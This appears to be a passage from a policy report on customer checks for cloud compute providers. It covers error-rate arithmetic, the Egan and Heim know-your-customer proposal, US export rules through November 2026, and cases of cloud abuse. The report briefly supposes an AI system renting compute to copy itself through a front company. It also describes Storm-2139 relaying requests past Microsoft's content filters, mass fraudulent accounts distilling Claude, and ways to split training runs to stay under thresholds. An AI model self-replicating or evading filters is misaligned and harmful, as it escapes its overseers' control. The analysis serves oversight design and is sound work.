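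A customer refused by Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be shut out of most of the market, but a smaller provider might still have enough capacity. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave alone owned around 14 times the capacity needed for the 60,000-chip training run described earlier. It might not have had that many chips free, so a refusal by all three companies could still delay or prevent a large training run. Running a copy of an open-weight model takes far less capacity, which almost any remaining provider could supply.

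A refusal also binds only the company that makes it. The effect of this can be calculated from the chance that a provider makes a mistake. Let q be the probability that a provider wrongly admits a bad applicant. It then refuses the applicant with probability 1 − q, and n providers that decide independently all refuse with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. So the chance of getting in somewhere is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

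| Chance of a mistake at each provider | 1 provider | 3 providers | 10 providers | 30 providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

If each provider has a 10% error rate, three providers form a fairly effective barrier, but thirty form almost none. Better checks can make up for a larger number of providers. Thirty providers that each make a mistake 1% of the time do about as well as three that each make one 10% of the time. A single provider with a 30% error rate would do slightly worse than those three. Concentration therefore helps only if the large firms are not much more careless than the small ones they replace.

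The calculation assumes that the providers' mistakes are independent. If they all buy identity checks from the same company, a forged passport that fools one might fool them all. If the checks always gave the same result, the chance of getting in would be 10% however many providers there were, so concentration would make no difference. But the calculation understates the chance of getting in if applicants learn from each refusal. If their chance of success rises from 10% at the first provider to 20% at the second and 30% at the third, they get in about half the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), rather than 27%.

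It also assumes that all providers make the same effort. Suppose two providers wrongly accept an applicant 1% of the time and a third does so half the time. An applicant who tries all three gets in 51% of the time, almost entirely because of the third provider, and a well-informed applicant would go there first. If one provider doesn't check at all, its q is 100% and the applicant always gets in. Customers who own suitable hardware are effectively their own provider, and nobody checks them.

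Extra gatekeepers make wrongdoing harder when a wrongdoer needs approval from all of them. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, discusses business deals in which lawyers, bankers and accountants each have some chance to prevent a fraud. If three gatekeepers each miss 10% of frauds, independently of one another, and any of them can stop the deal, only 0.1% of frauds get through (0.1³). Rival cloud companies don't add this protection, because a customer needs only one of them. A hosted model can have it if the developer and the cloud company that serves the model both check the same traffic.

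Concentration can also shut out honest customers, and Kraakman wanted to weigh the harm gatekeeping does to innocent people. If each provider wrongly refused 2% of honest applicants, a single provider would leave 2,000 out of every 100,000 without access. With three providers whose wrongful refusals were independent, about one in 100,000 would be refused by all three (0.02³ × 100,000).

### Splitting work among providers

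Some proposals would require providers to report customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Ansari describes one in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached the threshold. A customer can avoid such a rule by splitting the work among providers. If n providers each apply a threshold of T and share no records, a customer can use up to nT unreported. If they pool their records, the limit falls to T. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer could use up to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP unreported across thirty providers, but only 3 × 10²⁶ across three.

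This assumes that the customer can divide the work. Inference is easy to divide, since thirty copies of a model can answer thirty sets of prompts without communicating. Training is harder because the parts must combine their results. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, explain how training is becoming easier to divide. Several copies of a model each learn from part of the data and periodically synchronise their weights. Newer methods often reduce the communication required by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. Start-ups had already used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, although the models performed worse than conventionally trained ones of similar size.

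If a customer splits a training run across providers, a provider might notice large, regular transfers to another company's servers. But the computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a customer could delay synchronization to make the pattern harder to see. They think splitting will be difficult to detect unless providers share information, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try it.

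The limit of nT also assumes that each provider recognizes all of a customer's accounts as belonging to the same customer. Someone with five convincing false identities can use almost 5T at a single provider without being reported, and pooled records don't help if nobody links the identities. Identifying the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls a company, is therefore necessary even in a market with one provider. The limit also rises if some providers are less strict. A provider with a threshold of 10T adds as much unreported capacity as ten with a threshold of T, and a provider that reports nothing removes the limit.

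Any fixed threshold will gradually become less effective as training a given capability takes less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If the same rate applied to some dangerous capability, a training run that now needs eight times the threshold would only just reach it after 27 months, and a customer would no longer have to split the run to stay within it. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors in computing to develop new capabilities first, so overseeing those investors could address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Smaller organizations would later be able to train models with the same capabilities.

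### Sharing records instead of merging

Most of the benefit in both calculations comes from pooling what providers know. A merger would do this, but separate companies could also share their records. The table assumes that the error rate is 10% and, in the last row, that the first provider's refusal applies at every provider.

| Arrangement | Chance that a bad applicant gets in | Most computing a customer can use unreported |
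|---|---|---|
| One provider | 10% | Almost T |
| Three providers, nothing shared | 27% | Almost 3T |
| Thirty providers, nothing shared | 96% | Almost 30T |
| Thirty providers, refusals and usage shared | 10% | Almost T |

Common standards could also make supervision easier. For chip exports, Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies submit customer checks in a single machine-readable format. An online platform would compare the submissions with licenses and shipping records, then flag any customer who crossed a threshold without a check. Accredited auditors would do some of the work that BIS lacks the staff for. A similar system could cover many small compute providers, but the accreditation scheme does not exist yet. Companies would also have a reason not to report a customer who crossed a threshold, and cloud rentals have no shipping records that would reveal the omission.

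A shared register could leave out most small customers. Suppose thirty providers report only customers who use more than a tenth of T, and the register adds up what they report. A customer could stay below T in the register by using almost T at one provider and almost T/10 at each of the other 29, for a total of just under 3.9T. That is much more than T, but far less than the almost 30T possible without a register. The register would do little about misuse that needs only a few chips. To address that, providers would have to share refusals or confirmed cases of abuse, which reveal more about the individual customer.

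If providers share refusals, an honest applicant wrongly refused by one is refused by all of them. As with a monopoly, 2,000 out of 100,000 honest applicants then have no access. Providers could reduce that number by sharing the evidence and letting each company make its own decision, but some bad applicants would then get in on a later attempt.

Pooled data is also sensitive. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collection of reports on large-scale computing would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. Competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another. An error in a shared list would also spread to every company that relied on it.

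Concentration might make such a scheme easier to start. Three companies can agree on a format and an appeals procedure more easily than thirty can, and the three largest already account for most cloud spending. But those three could not cover the whole market on their own, because customers could still go to providers outside the scheme. Heim and colleagues think that even a well-designed American system would need other countries to adopt similar rules, or AI work would move to places with weaker oversight.

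## How would customer checks for compute work, and which are law?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check the customers who rent the most computing power, much as banks check their account holders. Congress has not adopted the scheme. The checks that US law requires grew out of export controls on China and depend mainly on where a customer has its headquarters.

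### From threshold to suspension

The scheme starts with a threshold, a total number of FLOP above which a customer must undergo checks. Egan and Heim suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models had reached that level. Training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months, so a developer at a quarter of the threshold could expect to reach it within one or two years. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better methods let developers do more with less compute, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

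A customer above the threshold would first have to prove its identity. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, along with the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner by name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. Under the US Treasury definition used in the scheme, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. If five people each owned 20% of a company, only the control test could identify any of them as beneficial owners.

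The provider would then compare these details with government registries. Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind a shell company. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, so the register would not help with most American shell companies.

Next, the customer would explain in general terms what it wants the computing power for. If it planned to rent the chips out to others, the provider would look into those customers too, which would partly solve the problem of resale between neoclouds and hyperscalers. The provider would also watch for signs that the customer's use didn't match its stated purpose, such as an unexpectedly large new order, or activity that looks like training when the customer had declared inference. Egan and Heim admit that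 a provider would struggle to verify a stated purpose. They suggest starting with the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the hours used, which the provider knows from the order.

The government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers who fit them. Possible signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive controlled American goods
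- strong links to a "country of concern" through owners, directors, internet addresses or large data transfers
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need

Finally, the provider could cut off a customer that reached 100% of the threshold without completing the checks, after warnings at, for example, 50% and 80%. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. Egan and Heim see the ability to cut off access as a major advantage of renting compute over selling chips. A provider can end a rental at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip, and its new owner can combine it with others.

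Compute providers may have to check for a kind of customer that banks have not had to worry about, an AI system that rents computing power to make copies of itself. Requiring every large customer to be a genuine legal entity might stop such a system, unless it could use a real company as a front.

### Counting a customer's use

To apply the threshold, a provider would use the formula for total FLOP given earlier. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and uses them at 40% of the peak. That comes to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 6.9 × 10²³ per day. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the customer would reach each stage on the following day:

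| Stage | If the provider knows that use is 40% of peak | If the provider assumes 100% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Warning at 50% | Day 73 | Day 29 |
| Warning at 80% | Day 116 | Day 47 |
| Threshold | Day 145 | Day 58 |

The two columns differ because billing records show how long the customer had the chips, but not how intensively it used them. Assuming the chips ran at full speed is simple and leaves the customer no way to understate its use, but it would also cover customers whose actual use is well below the threshold.

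A legal threshold would also have to specify the numerical precision of the calculations. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same rental can produce two different totals. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project uses two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment along the way. A company whose finished model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP might use up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ in all and cross the threshold without training a model that large.

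The warnings matter only for customers who approach the threshold gradually. Egan and Heim expected few of these, because they thought most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders for thousands of linked chips also usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so the provider would know in advance. The main way left to avoid the count is to split the computing among accounts or providers. Providers would look for single customers posing as several, and could compare customer lists through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest. US competition authorities had already said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and Egan and Heim wanted similar guidance for compute providers.

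### Why the burden looked small

Egan and Heim expected the checks to affect a few customers at a few American providers. They named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle, which could all afford compliance staff. The customers could afford the checks too, since by one estimate GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train. Microsoft had already called for such checks.

CoreWeave and dozens of other neoclouds now share much of the capacity outside the hyperscalers. This probably weakens the argument only modestly, because the number of investigations depends on how many customers cross the threshold, and a customer is no harder to investigate at CoreWeave than at Amazon. Having more providers would mainly mean more compliance teams, firms to inspect and information to exchange.

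Even with few providers, the regulator would know much less than the companies it supervised. Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department, with outside experts so that it wouldn't depend on the industry's advice. They also proposed spot checks on companies, penalties large enough to deter violations, and rewards for employees who report them.

The burden also looked small because the scheme left so much out. Egan and Heim excluded the large-scale running of finished models, though they thought overseeing it might be useful later. They accepted that some smaller models could help people develop biochemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but argued that a threshold low enough to catch those models would produce too much information to be useful and heavily burden the industry. They left such risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence work on known suspects.

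Someone running an open-weight model on eight rented H100s, at 40% of their peak performance, would need almost 500 years to reach the first warning in the example above.

### The cloud identity rule

A separate American effort would have covered small customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify and record the identity of foreigners who open accounts. The order was meant to combat hacking, since foreign hackers often rent American servers to disguise where an attack comes from. The Biden administration promised in 2023 to carry out the order. Egan and Heim saw a chance to combine it with their own scheme, with light checks for all IaaS customers and a full investigation above the threshold.

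In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to establish which customers were foreign and verify the identities of those customers and their beneficial owners. The rule set no minimum amount of computing, so a foreigner who rented one cheap server would have gone through the checks. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks. The rule would have let the department restrict or ban accounts linked to particular people or countries.

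The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. By then the reporting requirement had lost much of its legal basis, because it came from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2021 order on customer identity remained in place, but on its own it does not specify what a provider must check.

A later bill suggests that American providers still had no general duty to report misuse in 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June to let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor, said companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. The bill would hardly be needed if the law already required these reports.

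### Remote access and export controls

Export controls were slow to reach the cloud. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that the controls did not apply to selling computing power over a network. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a foreign data center could therefore let a customer remotely use a chip that the United States would not have allowed anyone to ship to the customer's country.

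Congress has tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a first version in September 2024 (Akin, *Remote Access Bill Passes House*, 2024) and a second on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The second version would let the government control remote access to American goods, software and technology where their use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to bill text quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Senate has not passed the bill, which PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still listed with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026.

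Three days after the House vote, the government used its power over the chips themselves to make some of them easier to export to China and Macau. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to export the Nvidia H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, where they previously expected to refuse them. In return, the exporter must meet several conditions, some of which concern remote users of the chips.

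The exporter has to obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and pass it to BIS. The procedures must keep out military users, organizations on the Entity List, and anyone working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The exporter must also list the intended IaaS users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter has to verify that nobody will give an undisclosed user the weights of a model trained on them, or give a prohibited user remote access to such a model.

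This is the closest US law comes to a know-your-customer requirement for compute, and it partly covers what people do as well as who they are. But it is a condition for one type of license and doesn't apply to a cloud company in Virginia or Frankfurt. It also relies on an American exporter to find out how a Chinese data center treats its customers, and on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to confirm the answers. BIS says it will do so routinely, though Avellar and Grunewald's account of its small budget and outdated technology gives some reason to doubt this.

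### The November 2026 rule

A much broader control took effect on November 19, 2026. It aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS issued it at their direction.

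The rule still does not treat the rental as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the license requirement applies to the chips. A supplier needs a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or transfer them within a country, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

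A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. Under US export law, knowledge generally includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberate ignorance can be evidence of that awareness. So a server maker has a reason to question the data center, and the data center to question its tenants. The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data center in Malaysia later rents chips it bought for local customers to a Chinese company on a large scale, that change can require a license.

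Data centers that already provided this much computing to such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. After that they "face future export restrictions". The rule is interim final, so it already applies, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19 and may still change it.

How the rule treats data centers in the United States is less clear. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering data centers anywhere. But Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data center in Virginia is not an export, and in US export law an "in-country transfer" is a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may therefore fall outside the new control. This would fit Wiley's view that the rule narrows the older position on cloud computing but does not overturn it.

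### How many chips count as significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export regulations. For an ordinary AI chip, the definition amounts to:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers do when they advertise a chip's speed. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is then 12,000,000 / 15,800, or about 760 chips.

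| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Most powerful chip eligible under the January rule | just under 21,000 | 572 |
| B200, a newer Nvidia chip | 36,000 | 330 |

This is a limit on capacity, regardless of how long the customer keeps the chips, whereas Egan and Heim proposed a limit on total use. A company using 760 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their peak would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the earlier example. At that rate, it would take about twelve years to reach the threshold. The new rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than a scheme for frontier training would, but only if they are headquartered in a country the rule covers.

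It is unclear whether chips rented by different customers in one building count together toward the threshold. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H100s there, they would exceed the threshold together but not individually. Morrison Foerster describes computing provided to "companies" with the relevant headquarters, which suggests a combined total. Wiley refers to computing provided to "an entity", which could mean a separate total for each customer.

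Operators must also add up capacity across linked data centers, meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. This prevents a provider from counting one large cloud service as several small data centers. A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, for a total of 2,800. The methods Kryś and colleagues describe for training over ordinary internet connections make such splitting more practical. Operators may also have reason to reduce links between their own sites. Morrison Foerster advises them to consider whether to separate the computing that serves the affected customers from the rest.

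### Headquarters and harmful conduct

The November rule in effect screens for nationality rather than misuse. If a carmaker from Shenzhen rented 800 H100s in Singapore to improve its braking software, the chips could require a license under the rule. If a criminal group with a company registered in Romania rented 5,000 in the same building to search for security holes in hospital systems, the identity of the users would not trigger a license requirement.

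The headquarters test predates this rule. It first appeared in export controls in November 2023, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in May that it still applied to chip exports. The test is practical because a provider can often use public records to find where a company's parent is based, but can't normally see what the company does with its chips. It also suits the rule's purpose, which is to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, including the AI laboratories that use overseas data centers, but it has little value for monitoring misuse.

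One exemption does depend on how customers use the chips. Stan reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Bills and power readings would rarely confirm that a customer is running such a system, so a provider would presumably have to rely on contracts and the customer's word, or examine the customer's use more closely than providers normally do.

The rule could also affect concentration. It requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government says the risk of diversion there is higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. A Malaysian neocloud would therefore face a licensing delay that Microsoft or Amazon would not, and some of its customers might move to the American companies.

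### Other countries' rules

China has a more general identity requirement than the United States. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires cloud providers to obtain their users' real identities. It applies however much computing a customer rents, so it covers the small customers whom Egan and Heim left out. The requirement could help the police trace an account after an attack, but it also gives the state another way to find people whose only offense is something they wrote.

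The European Union and the United Kingdom had no equivalent for cloud customers in general as of 2025. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but the developer must notify the authorities, and the company that rented out the chips has no duty to check. EU and UK cybersecurity rules for cloud companies cover how well a company protects its own systems and whether it reports serious incidents. A provider could comply without knowing much about its customers.

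### Privacy and cost

The main privacy objection is that providers would start inspecting what their customers do. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses billing information and never requires access to code or data. This answers the objection well when the provider only counts compute use, but less well when it tries to verify a customer's stated purpose, because billing data can't show whether that purpose is true.

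Customers would also have to give providers new personal information, such as owners' home addresses and identity numbers, which thieves could steal from the provider. The added risk is modest for a few dozen frontier developers, whose executives are mostly public figures. It would be much greater under a rule like the 2024 proposal, which would have covered every foreign IaaS customer, including dissidents who have good reasons not to give their names to a large company.

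Customers who have done nothing wrong could also match the high-risk profiles. Under Egan and Heim's list, a director's current post at a research institution in a country of concern could count against a customer, so someone who runs a medical start-up in London and teaches part-time in Beijing might match. The provider would only have to report such customers, but a cautious one might turn them away. Clear standards for refusal and a right of appeal would help, though the scheme doesn't set them out.

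Whether checks cost too much depends almost entirely on the size of the customer. If a thorough investigation costs $100,000, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $50 million training run. But a customer renting ten H100s for a weekend at $3 per chip-hour would pay $1,440, so even a $100 check would add 7%. Automated checks are cheaper, and a regular customer would not need a new one each weekend. Still, checking every customer would be expensive in total. For a rough comparison, financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022.

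Open-weight models make small rentals sufficient for a good deal of misuse. But checks cost more relative to the bill for small customers than for the few large ones, and it is easiest to hide among the small customers. Egan and Heim suggested light checks for everyone and thorough ones for the largest customers, which is probably the most sensible compromise. However, a light check may require little more than a name, a card and a scanned passport, all of which a determined criminal can buy.

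Official estimates can understate the burden of these checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the January rule to add 100 license applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but it can hardly include investigating a foreign data center's remote users.

### Which routes the measures touch

None of these measures would require anyone to examine what users type into a hosted model, so control of that route is largely left to the operator's own rules. The January rule comes closest, because it restricts who may use models trained on the licensed chips. An identity requirement without a threshold would cover the most people running open-weight models on rented chips, although it would mainly help investigators after the harm was done. Export controls can affect who obtains chips for private hardware,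 but they do not affect anyone who already owns a suitable computer.

| Measure | Status | Training on rented chips | Abuse of hosted models | Open-weight models on rented chips | Own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal | Customers above the threshold | No | No | Only if extended to very large in-house clusters |
| 2024 cloud identity rule | Proposed; not final by mid-2025 | Foreign customers' identity; reports on some large models | No | Foreign customers' identity | No |
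| January 2026 export rule | In force | Remote users of licensed chips in China and Macau | Prohibited users of models trained on those chips | Remote users of licensed chips in China and Macau | Buyers of the licensed chips |
| November 2026 export rule | In force, open to comment | Customers' headquarters, above about 760 H100s | Not directly | Customers' headquarters, above about 760 H100s | Buyers in five more countries |
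| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House; in a Senate committee in August 2026 | Could require licenses for foreign users | Possibly, if the government controls the software | Could require licenses for foreign users | No |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Possibly, if a cloud company hosts the model | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | No |
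| Chinese identity law | In force in China | Customers' identity | Users' identity, for many online services | Customers' identity | No |

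## What do cases of cloud abuse show?

Few laws require compute providers to look for misuse, so what they catch depends largely on their own efforts and on tips from outsiders. Five cases give some idea of how well this works. Two concern hosted models, and a third concerns a military unit that rented storage and AI services. In the other two, criminals and political hackers used ordinary servers and internet addresses for fraud and for attacks on websites. Those two cases don't depend on AI, but the cloud companies faced the same limits as a company that rents out chips, since their customer details might be false and they didn't routinely see customers' content.

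### Stolen keys to a hosted model

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. A program sends an API key with each request to show which account the request belongs to, and anyone who has the key can use the account. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft alleges that the group behind the thefts, which it calls Storm-2139, built software that relayed other people's requests through the stolen accounts and helped those requests get past the filters. Users made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities.

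Microsoft could detect the images because it hosts the model. Its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, normally runs prompts and responses through classifiers that detect sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm material. Other software identifies accounts where such material appears often, and authorized employees can then read the flagged requests. Microsoft stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days for this purpose. Customers with sensitive data can apply to have the monitoring turned off, which presumably makes their keys more valuable to a thief.

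Customer checks would not have prevented the abuse, since the accounts belonged to real companies that would have passed them. Three of the unnamed defendants apparently used the stolen access without making anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so a content filter would not have exposed them.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on December 19, 2024, nearly five months after the discovery, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let the company seize a website that the group relied on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group then blamed one another, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the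 United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft considers the group's reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent, but worried messages on a discussion board are weak evidence that the abuse declined. The company also acknowledged that no disruption is complete in a day.

Microsoft's size probably helped most after the discovery. A small host could run similar filters but could hardly afford a crime unit, months of investigation and a federal lawsuit against people on three continents. Even so, Microsoft saw only part of the operation. Microsoft's complaint describes a relay that saved images on an Amazon server in Virginia and sent traffic through the network company Cloudflare. Three of the four named defendants had versions of the software for other companies' AI services, including Google's.

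### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on the responses of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill its model, Claude, and does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

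That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer who used Claude every day might also reach. Many of the prompts looked harmless, such as a typical request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same narrow request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. Anthropic traced the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses and other technical data, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

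This is the clearest of the five cases in favor of concentration, because nobody could have recognized the pattern from one account. However, the operator may not need to be very large. Anthropic identified DeepSeek's campaign, which was small enough that MiniMax's was almost 90 times as big. If MiniMax had divided its 13 million exchanges equally among thirty operators, each would have received about 430,000, nearly three times DeepSeek's total. Each operator could perhaps have noticed its part if it had looked as hard as Anthropic did. Anthropic has only about 2% of the cloud market by revenue. For this kind of monitoring, a company's share of the cloud market matters less than whether it sees all the use of a particular model.

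Resellers made the campaigns harder to stop. They spread traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that offer Claude, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the categories that fraudsters exploited most. It also shares technical warning signs with other developers, cloud companies and authorities.

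Anthropic gives no dates that would show how long the campaigns lasted. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by the time Anthropic published its account, the three companies had obtained more than 16 million exchanges, and banning an account doesn't remove what its user has copied.

Anthropic's claims call for some caution because it competes with all three companies and used the case to argue for export controls. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security, OpenAI similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. This makes Anthropic's account of DeepSeek more credible, although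 OpenAI is also a competitor.

### Scam websites inside large clouds

Funnull was a content delivery network, a company that keeps websites fast by serving them from many locations. Some of its customers ran fake trading platforms, imitation casinos and shopping sites designed to steal passwords. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull was linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. American victims had reported losses of over $200 million, averaging more than $150,000 each.

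Funnull obtained internet addresses from large cloud companies and assigned them to its customers' websites. In its report *Infrastructure Laundering*, the computer security company Silent Push counted over 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In December 2024, the two companies supplied nearly 40% of the addresses in Funnull's network.

Silent Push mapped the network using public records that show which address a website name leads to. The rented addresses were all linked to a few domain names that Funnull controlled, so anyone who knew those names could list the addresses. Silent Push published its first analysis in October 2024. In January, its researchers found dozens of the same Amazon and Microsoft addresses still forwarding Funnull's traffic, according to Krebs on Security (2025), a news site about computer crime.

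Amazon replied that it already knew about the activity and was suspending the accounts before it saw the research. It also denied making money from Funnull, saying Funnull had obtained the addresses by fraud and never paid for them. If so, Amazon had a financial reason to stop the abuse that it would not have with a criminal who paid. The Treasury, however, describes Funnull as buying addresses in bulk from major cloud companies. Both accounts could be true if they concern different providers.

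Zach Edwards, a researcher at Silent Push, told Krebs on Security he was surprised that Amazon could catch more than 1,200 addresses without connecting them to one company. Silent Push thinks Funnull used "mules", people who opened or acquired accounts without revealing whom they were for, which would plausibly explain why Amazon missed the connection. Unless the accounts shared details such as a payment method, Amazon would have had to know Funnull's domain names and compare every newly rented address with them. A company of Amazon's size could easily run that comparison once someone told it which domains to look for, but its size did not help it identify them.

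The provider removed most of the addresses after a few days to a few weeks, and Funnull then acquired new ones. In May 2025, the Treasury imposed sanctions that barred American companies from dealing with Funnull, and the FBI published technical details of its network.

Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) found that the network was still using addresses from Amazon, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, while CTG Server, a smaller host, remained its backbone. The network had also set up front companies that did not use the Funnull name. One claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, although it had registered its domain name only in March 2025. Even a basic know-your-customer (KYC) check could have found this discrepancy, but it would not help if the network used someone else's account.

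### Attacks that take less than an hour

The Russian hacker group NoName057(16) tries to knock the websites of Russia's perceived enemies offline by flooding them with traffic. It favors the network Stark Industries Solutions, which appeared around the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Experts told Krebs on Security that much of the malicious traffic from Stark passed through American cloud providers. Richard Hummel of NETSCOUT, a network security company, said that the group was good at cycling through new cloud accounts. Even if a provider closed an account within an hour, the group would already have done its damage.

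The sign of abuse in this case was the attack itself, which victims and network security companies could see without access to anyone's account. A provider that waited for such a sign would act too late, however large its abuse team. Stricter checks when customers open accounts might slow the group down, but it could switch to stolen accounts.

The benefit of quick detection therefore depends on how long the misuse takes. A provider has months to notice a large training run, and removing a scam website after a week could still protect some people. But if a hosted model gives someone dangerous instructions in one response, closing the account afterwards can only prevent further requests.

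### A military customer and a newspaper report

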